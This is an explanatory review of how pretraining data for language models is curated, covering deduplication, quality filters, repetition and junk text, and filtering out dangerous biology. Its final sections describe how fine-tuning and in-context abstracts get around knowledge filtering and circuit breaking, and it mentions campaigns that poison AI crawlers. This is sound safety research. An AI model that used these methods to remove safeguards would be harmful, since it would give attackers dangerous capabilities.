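A developer who doesn't want to process web pages can combine datasets that others have already cleaned, but many of these datasets come from the same crawls. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project for training language models, handled this with a pipeline called Datakit. The project gathered 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text came from a few large developers.

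Deduplication across all the datasets removed 2.33 billion documents (12% of the total) containing 2.13 trillion tokens (8%), so the deleted copies were shorter than average. Such copies survive because each developer can compare only the documents in their own collection, and so can't tell when another developer's dataset contains the same page.

Duplicates also remain within individual datasets. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion written by a language model. The other 4.4 trillion are four times the number of unique tokens in DCLM-Baseline. This implies that only about 1.1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, so most of the dataset repeats the rest.

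Datakit next deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with benchmark answers. This removed only 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the total, but even a few leaked answers can distort a benchmark score. Held warns that a file labelled as training data may contain a benchmark's test questions.

Datakit kept most of the remaining text, including the low-quality part, and varied how often the model trained on each part. Held argues that messy text is still useful because much of the text a model is given in use is messy. The pipeline sorted the documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate quality thresholds for types of content such as code, prose and mathematics. This gave 200 buckets, each with a sampling weight. Setting a bucket's weight to zero is equivalent to filtering it out. If a bucket holds 10 billion tokens and its weight is 2% in a run of 1 trillion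 tokens, the model trains on the whole bucket twice.

The Marin team chose the weights by training just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitting a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights. They then used the regression to look for a better mixture. There are only about five runs for each of the 200 weights, so the regression can probably estimate the effect of large groups of buckets well, but not the exact best weight for each bucket. The results also depend on the chosen benchmarks, as is usual for such methods. Still, the approach tests each decision about low-quality text by its effect on trained models, while most pipelines rely on a fixed cut-off.

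### Why flaws survive curation

Some flaws enter the data before any filter runs, when a program extracts the text from web pages. Extraction programs differ most on content with a special layout, such as tables and code. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, found that the choice of program changed scores by up to 10 percentage points on WikiTQ, which asks questions about tables, and by up to 3 points on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A filter cannot restore table cells that the extraction program has run together. It may also reject a good page because the extraction damaged it, which helps explain why running several extraction programs in parallel yields more usable text.

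Better text extraction is usually slower or yields less text. In the FLUX team's tests, models trained on text from trafilatura averaged 43.3%, compared with 40.9% for resiliparse, but trafilatura took seven times as long and produced 35% less English text. DCLM's developers had found a much smaller difference in quality between the two programs and chose resiliparse because it was faster. The FLUX team chose another fast program, Apex, and relied on later steps to clean up its output. Models trained on text from Apex averaged 41.2%.

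Filters also have to use little compute. The FLUX team needed 30 minutes to classify 100 billion tokens with a fastText classifier and 21.5 hours with a 110-million-parameter BERT model. Lightweight classifiers rely almost entirely on word choice, and some people now produce text that exploits this.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from "tarpits", programs that trap AI crawlers in endless generated nonsense. These tarpits use a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what tends to follow the previous few words in real text. Runs of two or three words look normal, but whole sentences are meaningless. DCLM's fastText classifier uses only single words and word pairs, and it accepted these pages about as often as it accepted ordinary English pages from the crawl.

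The same study looked at text from Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds deliberately flawed documents to AI crawlers. FineWeb's filters kept 27 of 158 documents that the researchers had checked by hand. Of the documents kept, 23 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% of all 158. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of defective text, but it gives no sign that filtering lowered that share. These pages may be a tiny part of the web, so the results are better evidence about the filters than about the amount of nonsense in public datasets.

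Another weakness is that most filters keep or discard whole pages. When a useful article is surrounded by advertisements, they either discard the article or keep the advertisements with it. The FLUX team compared four sets of rules, each followed by deduplication, using models with 530 million parameters trained on 10.6 billion tokens.

| Rules | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.8 |
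| Standard rules for whole documents | 23.4 billion | 44.2 |
| More document rules, plus some deletion of lines | 21.0 billion | 44.7 |
| FLUX: more deletion of lines, no list of banned words | 27.2 billion | 45.5 |

FLUX's rules kept 16% more text than the standard rules and gave a higher score. They delete bad lines and keep the rest of the page, unless the deletions exceed 5% of the page's tokens. However, the last version also dropped C4's "bad words" filter, which deletes whole pages, so the table doesn't show how much of the recovered text came from each change.

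Finally, developers often copy a threshold from an earlier pipeline without retesting it. DCLM's classifier accepts documents with a score of at least 0.018. When the FLUX team combined it with their own classifier, that threshold gave lower accuracy than a stricter one of 0.025. A threshold can also separate documents of nearly equal value. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) divided documents into numbered buckets by classifier score and tested each bucket by continuing to train a model on it. Bucket 19, the highest, was far better than the rest, while buckets 12 to 18 were almost equally good. A filter that kept only the documents above bucket 15, for example, would have discarded buckets 12 to 15, which were about as good as buckets 16 to 18.

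### Removing bad text and recovering good text

A new dataset can beat an old one by having less bad text or more good text. Having less bad text helps even in short training runs, since every step uses better text on average. Having more good text helps mainly in runs long enough to use up the old dataset. Every model in the FLUX table trained on 10.6 billion tokens, far fewer than were left after filtering with any of the four sets of rules. The larger amount of text that FLUX kept therefore couldn't have helped, so its higher score must come from a better mix of text or from chance.

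Nemotron-CC illustrates gains in both quality and size. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The model trained on the dataset's high-quality subset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on DCLM. The model trained on the full dataset only matched the DCLM model, but the full dataset is larger than DCLM. Nvidia kept more text from the crawl partly by combining several classifiers and by exempting pages they rated highly from the usual rules about form.

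In a run of 15 trillion tokens, a model trained on Nemotron-CC scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.5 points higher on average over ten tasks. Meta trained Llama with its own data and methods, so this comparison can't show how much the recovered text helped. Nemotron-CC also includes text written by a language model, which makes the effect of the recovered text even harder to isolate.

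Some good text lies outside the web pages that most pipelines process. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes 3 trillion tokens taken from PDF files in Common Crawl, which public datasets had largely ignored. Its developers turned to PDFs because they thought FineWeb had effectively exhausted Common Crawl's ordinary pages. GC-LLM's higher yield from such pages suggests they were too pessimistic.

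How much selection alone can improve a model depends on the target. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reaching the same performance with less data from raising the performance that a model can reach. It concludes that if the training objective and the target are the same, no way of selecting or reweighting the data can improve the model's final performance, only how soon the model reaches it. In the Pile experiment, the target was text from the Pile itself, so by this reasoning the filter could save training steps but not lower the loss that unlimited training would reach.

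Selection can also improve final performance when the target differs from the pool, as exam questions differ from web pages. The researchers propose checking this in advance by training a model on the uncurated data and comparing its loss on that data with its loss on the target. A gap suggests that curation could improve final performance as well as save time. This argument applies to mixing and selecting text that is already in the pool. Extracting more text from PDFs or damaged pages enlarges the pool, so it can help even where selection can't.

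### What frontier loss curves show about data

The largest developers keep their training data private, but two of them have published how their models' pretraining loss has changed over time. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave figures for OpenAI and proposed loss as a shared measure for setting safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve.

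OpenAI's figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

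These curves help narrow down where progress came from because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A fall in loss must therefore come from more compute, a better pretraining recipe or better data.

The curves don't show how much each of those three causes contributed. Suppose every doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by 0.05. A fall of 0.15 then takes three doublings, or a factor of eight. A company could achieve this by using eight times the compute with the same data, or by doubling the compute and using data with a multiplier of four, and the curve would look the same. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help, but it would still combine the effects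 of data and recipes.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a plausible explanation for OpenAI's acceleration. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models. This explanation gives data no special role. Better data could be part of that research, but the curve does not show how much.

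Another difficulty is that the test text is all code, so a company could lower its loss by adding more code to the training mixture, without getting any better at filtering web pages. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change, and that the set of held-out text is small. Losses are hard to compare between companies too, because their tokenizers and data differ. To measure how much of the improvement came from data, a company would have to train the same recipe on its old and new corpora with equal compute, as Patel and Han did with public corpora.

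## How model size, compute and data supply change the benefit of filtering

Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less in large models than in the tiny ones they trained. One possible reason is that a strict filter makes the average token more useful but leaves fewer tokens. A short training run ends before the shortage matters, but a long one has to repeat tokens, and the model learns less from each repetition.

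Small experiments can hide this problem. Suppose a filter leaves 100 billion tokens. A developer who tests it with runs of 20 billion tokens never repeats a document, but a full run of 1 trillion tokens would repeat the filtered text ten times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies such differences in repetition as an overlooked reason why small experiments on data mixtures fail to predict the best mixture for larger runs.

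### How quickly repeated text loses value

The standard estimate of what repeated text is worth comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on subsets of C4, and fitted a formula for effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

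U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant they estimated at 15.4. The formula approximates a series in which each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. With 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
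| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,059 billion | 66% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,518 billion | 38% |

However many passes the model makes, the effective total never exceeds 16.4 times the unique text, or 1,640 billion tokens here. The first few repetitions raise the loss very little compared with training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

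The formula is a rough guide: it explained about 78% of the variation in the runs used to fit it. In the formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but can never increase the loss, so Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs in which extra passes clearly increased it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) argues that a scaling law for repeated data should also capture this harm, which comes from overfitting.

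The formula also gives all unique text equal weight. Adjusting it for quality shows how filtering and repetition interact. Suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens, and a filter keeps 100 billion of them, each worth two average tokens. The table gives the effective tokens from each dataset, measured in average tokens.

| Tokens processed | Filtered text | Unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.56 trillion (10 passes) | 1.00 trillion (1 pass) |
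| 2 trillion | 2.38 trillion (20 passes) | 1.97 trillion (2 passes) |
| 3 trillion | 2.81 trillion (30 passes) | 2.88 trillion (3 passes) |
| 4 trillion | 3.04 trillion (40 passes) | 3.73 trillion (4 passes) |

The filter helps until just before 3 trillion training tokens and hurts after that. If each filtered token were worth three average ones, the point where it starts to hurt would come between 5 and 6 trillion tokens. A better filter delays that point, but a long enough training run will still reach it if the best performance attainable with the filtered text is lower than with the full pool.

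Muennighoff and colleagues also tested two filters on models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens. Training for almost two passes over the quarter of the text with the lowest perplexity improved benchmark scores. Strict deduplication, which left only enough text for a quarter of the run, did not improve them. They recommended filtering only noisy datasets when text is scarce. C4 had already been cleaned once, so these tests are weak evidence about raw web text.

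### Filter thresholds that depend on compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that developers should choose a filter's threshold to suit the compute budget. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A common filter kept the 10% of pairs whose caption best fitted the image. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered pairs was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million, the model trained on the whole pool was ahead, and the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each pair more than 30 times.

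Similarly, under their scaling law, keeping the top 10% was best for runs of up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% after that. CLIP models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Filtering may therefore stop helping after quite a different number of repetitions for language models.

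Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found a similar crossing in language models. They mixed ordinary DCLM text with a small high-quality set chosen by DCLM's fastText classifier, and varied how strictly it was chosen. The top 5% of documents worked best at first, but the top 10% did better after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which held only 26 million tokens.

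Repetition may not explain all of that gap. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the classifier's own training examples, and Nait Saada and colleagues had found that strict filtering can raise loss on such examples even when no text repeats.

Mixing in fresh text makes repetition much less harmful. In these experiments, the best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of the run, to as many as 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted after fewer passes but still reached a lower loss than smaller models.

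Instead of choosing a single quality threshold, a developer can repeat good documents more often than mediocre ones. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into bands by quality and compared different mixtures. One mixture took 80% of its tokens from the best 5% of the text, repeating that text 16 times. Another took 48% from the same text, repeating it about 10 times. Two models with 850 million parameters, each trained on one of these mixtures, had similar losses early on, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished worse.

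Liu and colleagues then fitted a scaling law to 27 runs and used it to find a good mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The mixture took 50% of its tokens from the best 5% of the text, 49% from the next 15% and 1% from the next 20%. It left out the worst 60%, even though the best text appeared ten times. This mixture beat the four others they tried, so strict filtering combined with repetition was still a good choice at that scale.

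The evidence that thresholds should loosen as compute grows is weaker when text doesn't run out. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the threshold across model sizes and run lengths and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. This conflicts with what the BETR researchers found by extrapolation. Even the strictest filter in Nait Saada and colleagues' main experiments left enough text for a single pass, which may be why they saw no trend.

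### When unfiltered web text gives the lowest loss

Mohri and colleagues tested whether a model with enough compute needs any filter. They used their random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool as a small stand-in for the whole web and compared it with its five filtered versions. These ranged from the stop-word filter alone, which kept about half of the tokens, to the full DCLM-Baseline recipe, which kept about 2%.

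They trained models of several sizes on each version, from a fraction of a pass to very many passes. Every point on their curves is a separate run with its own learning rate schedule. They also tuned the weight decay, which limits overfitting by shrinking the parameters a little at each step. They mainly measured the average loss on three kinds of clean text (C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection written by a language model), so the unfiltered pool had no advantage from resembling the test data.

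In short runs, the unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it became the best after enough training, and this happened sooner for larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, kept improving up to 100 billion training tokens, but its loss on the pool showed no sign of catching up with its loss on four of the five filtered versions.

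The DCLM-Baseline recipe left only 14 million tokens, very little for a model with a billion parameters, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results. Results on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier.

They next enlarged the pool and compared it only with its RefinedWeb version. They defined the crossing point as when a model trained on the pool beats the best loss that a model of the same size can reach on the filtered text, however long it trains. The results below are for models with 1 billion parameters, with compute estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token.

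| Size of unfiltered pool | Passes before the crossing | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

With a pool 15 times as large, training on the unfiltered data needed about 150 times as much compute to overtake training on the filtered version, because the filtered version also grew and became harder to beat. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data for this to happen, and the full set of experiments went up to 7 billion parameters. With the 10-billion-token pool and an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered training never overtook filtered training. Loss can start to rise again after a hundred or more passes, so if unfiltered training hasn't overtaken by then, it may never do so.

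### Adding junk to the pool

If unfiltered text is better because it contains more useful information, adding pure junk should still do harm. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding their documents of made-up words to the 670-million-token pool. The junk clearly raised the loss of the smallest model. This effect shrank as models grew, and adding 20% junk eventually lowered the loss slightly. They suggest that the junk may have limited overfitting, or that strings of short "words" separated by spaces resemble real text in some way.

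In another test, Mohri and colleagues added real web documents with the words in random order. This text is harder to tell from ordinary English, and it harmed the smallest model more. But after about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as ordinary ones. The researchers expect that mix to outperform the original data too with longer training, but their runs ended before it did.

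Documents with shuffled words can help because the pool didn't already contain them. Shuffling removes the word order but keeps the vocabulary and topic. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that the words are related.

Shuffled text did lasting harm only on the first token of a document, where the model trained with it lost its advantage. At that point the model has no context to show whether the text is shuffled, so its prediction has to allow for both kinds. After a few words, it can distinguish them. This supports the idea that large models handle junk text by learning to recognise it and predict it separately.

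### Why a larger model has room for junk

Mohri and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of this idea. Replace the language model with a matrix that turns an input into a prediction. The rank r of the matrix is the number of independent patterns it can represent, and it plays the role of model size. The data come from several tasks, such as predicting English and predicting gibberish, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The lowest possible average error is then

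error = Σ σ(j)², summed over j > r, plus unavoidable noise

The numbers σ(1), σ(2) and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the combined data, from strongest to weakest. In the simplest case, each task contributes one pattern, which is stronger if the task is more common or its outputs are larger.

Suppose English contributes a pattern with σ² = 4 and junk contributes one with σ² = 5. A rank-1 matrix can fit only one of them. Training fits the junk pattern because that reduces the total error more, which leaves an error of 4 on English. Filtering out the junk would remove that error. A rank-2 matrix fits both patterns, so filtering has no benefit.

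The argument shows how increasing model size could make junk harmless, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it does not account for overfitting or the training time spent on junk. It also requires that the model can distinguish the tasks by their inputs. A false statement about the capital of France starts just like a true one, so extra capacity would not help.

For false text, Mohri and colleagues derive a separate rule. They assume that a large model predicts an answer by a kind of vote among similar training documents. If a share P of those documents gives the right answer, and the filter keeps a fraction c of the correct documents and w of the wrong ones, then

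reduction in loss from filtering = −ln(P + (1 − P) × w/c)

Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong documents (w) than of the correct ones (c). If 90% of the documents are correct (P = 0.9), a filter that keeps half of the correct documents and a tenth of the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.08. Even a perfect filter would lower it by only 0.11, because most of the documents are already correct. A very strict filter that kept 1% of the correct documents and 2% of the wrong ones would raise the loss by about 0.10. Mohri and colleagues' brief check of web documents suggests that P is high for common exam subjects. It could be much lower for rumours, or for subjects that attract mostly cranks.

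### The projected crossing for the whole web

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for DCLM-Pool's 240 trillion tokens to beat the RefinedWeb-filtered version. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from DeepSeek V4, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both were close to 10³⁰ FLOPs.

The two assumptions lead to very different training runs. By the usual compute formula, 10³⁰ FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for about 42 passes over the pool. With the same compute and four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

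Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2025 model card that the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The projected crossing is 2,000 times higher, at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, still only a tenth of the compute needed. If these figures are right, filtering will help developers get the most from their compute for several more years.

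The projection is weakly supported. The largest pool in the experiments held 10 billion tokens, so the projection extrapolates by a factor of 24,000. Some of the crossing points it relies on were also extrapolated, from runs that ended too early to reach them. The two methods agree closely, but they use the same measurements, so an error in those would affect both. RefinedWeb was also the only filter in the larger experiments, and a filter that discards only gibberish might stay useful for longer.

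Mohri and colleagues list other limits of their study. They trained only dense models, and they didn't change the mix of text during training or give some documents more weight. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, may be less stable on messy data. The pool dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-written text. Small random samples of the pool also contain few duplicates, while the full pool contains many.

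### Repeating a small filtered set

Other experiments seem to favour the opposite approach. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text gave better benchmark scores than one pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, so training with ten passes used only about 25 billion unique tokens.

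The result depended on weight decay. The table shows Core scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline.

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

With the usual weight decay, ten passes over the same text scored 0.061 points worse than one pass over fresh text. With doubled weight decay, ten passes scored only 0.027 points worse than the best single-pass run. A developer who tested repetition without adjusting weight decay would conclude that the benefit of a strict filter disappears after far fewer passes than it really does.

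This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, because the experiment stopped after one pass over the looser dataset. Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset until the model stopped improving. With 10 billion tokens of unfiltered text, their 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes to outperform the one trained on filtered text. Fang and colleagues themselves expect that repeating RefinedWeb a few times would beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times when text is much scarcer than compute.

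They also found that a larger model trained on the same number of tokens could repeat data fewer times before its performance suffered. Looser filters therefore suit large models better, both because these models use up a small dataset sooner and because low-quality text harms them less.

Fang and colleagues also tested repeating individual documents. They cut DCLM-Baseline to 280 billion tokens, keeping its many duplicates, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens drawn from it. When they drew the tokens without regard to quality, the model's Core score was 34.1. Removing the duplicates and then including more copies of better documents, up to five each, raised the score to 41.2. Much of the gain came from removing uncontrolled duplicates, since a version that spread its copies over as many good documents as possible scored 40.4.

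The supply problem is more pressing in languages other than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered about 500 million German web documents for coherence, information and educational value. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, repeating the smaller datasets as needed, and averaged the models' accuracy over six benchmarks.

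| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.4% |
| Coherent documents | 100 billion | 1.0 | 36.5% |
| Educational documents | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6% |
| Documents that pass all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2% |
| An earlier German quality filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1% |

The strictest of their own filters did best, although the last row shows that repeating a small, badly filtered dataset does not help. When they doubled the training budget to 200 billion tokens, the model went through the 28 billion tokens 7.2 times and still clearly outperformed one trained only on new random documents. Starting with random text and switching to the best text halfway did worse than using the best text throughout.

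Among models with 1 billion parameters, those trained on filtered text led those trained on random text by 5.1 percentage points at 100 billion tokens, compared with 4.9 for the smaller models. So the benefit of filtering did not shrink with model size here. But no model was trained on the random text more than once, and the full pool was large enough for a longer run without repetition. The benchmarks also mostly tested knowledge and school science, which suits a filter for educational text. Aynetdinov and colleagues did not report loss on ordinary German prose, where the models trained on random text might have done better.

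### Random tokens in the training text

Random noise contains nothing worth learning, so adding it to training data isolates the effect of useless text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to OpenWebText and trained GPT-2-sized models for 300,000 steps. That is about 197 billion tokens, or roughly 25 passes over the clean text. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

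Part of this small increase in loss came from training steps spent on noise instead of clean text. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained on the same amount of clean text. The loss on the noise itself fell very slowly, so the models learned little from it. On text from Wikipedia and scientific preprints, the models trained with noise had a slightly lower loss than the model trained only on clean text.

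The experiment shows that noise does little damage to the finished model. But the noise may still waste a lot of compute, because late in a long run even a 1% rise in loss can take much more training to make up.

The paper's warning about damage to practical tasks has weaker support. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features and averaged accuracy over four text classification tasks. The clean model scored 71.2% and the model with 20% random noise scored 71.3%. Accuracy fell by about 1.4 points only with a different kind of noise, which used a narrow range of the vocabulary, and the drop disappeared with a slightly more powerful classifier.

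Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, also found that models tolerate moderate corruption. They added controlled amounts of noise to training text and included data quality in a scaling law. As quality fell, the effective amount of data fell by a smaller proportion.

### How these results fit with the Pile experiment

In the Pile experiment, deleting the 16% of sequences with negative values let GPT-2 reach its target loss in about 25% fewer steps. Mohri and colleagues found that deleting text eventually raises the lowest loss a model can reach. These results can both be true because they concern different limits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) separates training that is short of compute, short of data or short of model capacity. The Pile experiment was short of compute. Its second GPT-2 trained on only 164 million tokens of cleaned text, with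 plenty left over, so new sequences could replace the deleted ones. In Mohri and colleagues' long runs, deleted documents had to be replaced by repeating others.

Model capacity may also have played a part. Early in training, a page of digits and a page of prose may produce gradients that change the same parameters in opposite directions, and a small model may have too little capacity to handle both. A larger model, or one trained for longer, could learn to process the two with separate parts of the network, so that junk would no longer undo what the model had learned from prose. The rank argument and the junk tests fit this interpretation, as does DataRater's smaller improvement in loss on the Pile in larger models. But nobody has tested it on the text deleted in the Pile experiment.

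However, the German filter helped larger models at least as much as smaller ones, and D4 and DCLM's classifier produced clear gains in models with around 7 billion parameters. Ru and colleagues' models were the same size as the GPT-2 in the Pile experiment but had about 1,200 times as much training, and they tolerated 20% noise well. This suggests the length of training matters more than size alone, at least for junk as easy to recognise as random tokens.

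A direct test would repeat the Pile experiment at several model sizes, from about 15 million to 7 billion parameters. At each size, separate models would train on the original text, the text without the negatively valued sequences, and the text without a random 16%. The researchers would run this comparison in two settings. In the first, there would be enough text that nothing repeats. In the second, all three versions would come from a small fixed pool, and the models would train for up to a hundred passes, with weight decay tuned for each run. The researchers would use several random seeds and measure both the number of steps needed to reach a range of target losses and the lowest loss reached.

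Training without repeated text would isolate the effect of model capacity. If the saving shrank steadily as models grew, that would support the interpretation, especially if the gradients of the deleted text also conflicted less with the validation gradient in larger models. If the saving stayed near 25% at every size and filtering was harmful only in the small fixed pool, the supply of text would be enough to explain the difference between the two results.

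## What removing toxic or dangerous content does to a model

Developers filter out toxic or dangerous text to change what a model knows or how it behaves. Such text doesn't necessarily slow learning, so a filter can succeed without making training faster. To judge the filter, a developer needs to know what it removes, how much it reduces general ability, how much compute it takes, and whether its effect lasts through later training. Lasting effects matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further.

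Many developers filter out harmful text, but their methods differ. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their methods into eight strategies. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the developers removed sexual and similar content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, and left filters tailored to individual harms for the future. Such efforts are hard to compare because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), model cards, the documents developers publish alongside models, often omit how much text the filter removed and how much compute it took.

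### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword list.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. This simple text search cleared about 92% of pretraining documents.
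2. **Classifier.** A small BERT-type model reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove. Its training examples included ordinary biology, so that it could learn to tell a school text on cells from a paper on making a virus spread more easily.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the language model, because it didn't have to process most of the corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist text. In the first stage, they filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents. In the final stage, they compared two filters. The keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list plus the classifier removed only 4.96%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the list flagged.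 They repeated a little text in the filtered datasets so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. The standard test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, close to the roughly 50% at which they stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a stricter version of the test in which the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability after a correction for length.

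On the stricter version of the test, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on LAMBADA, on HellaSwag, on a test of physical common sense, or on the parts of MMLU outside biology and related medical subjects.

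### How long the ignorance lasts

To test whether the effect lasts, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This is likely because circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

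The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could train for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers placed a relevant research abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across most attacks. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

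The researchers also tried adding false documents about the same biology to the final training stage. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the documents made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary.

### Filtering single tokens

If a history of a port town has one paragraph on treating cholera, a document filter for medical text must either remove the whole history or keep the medical paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu.

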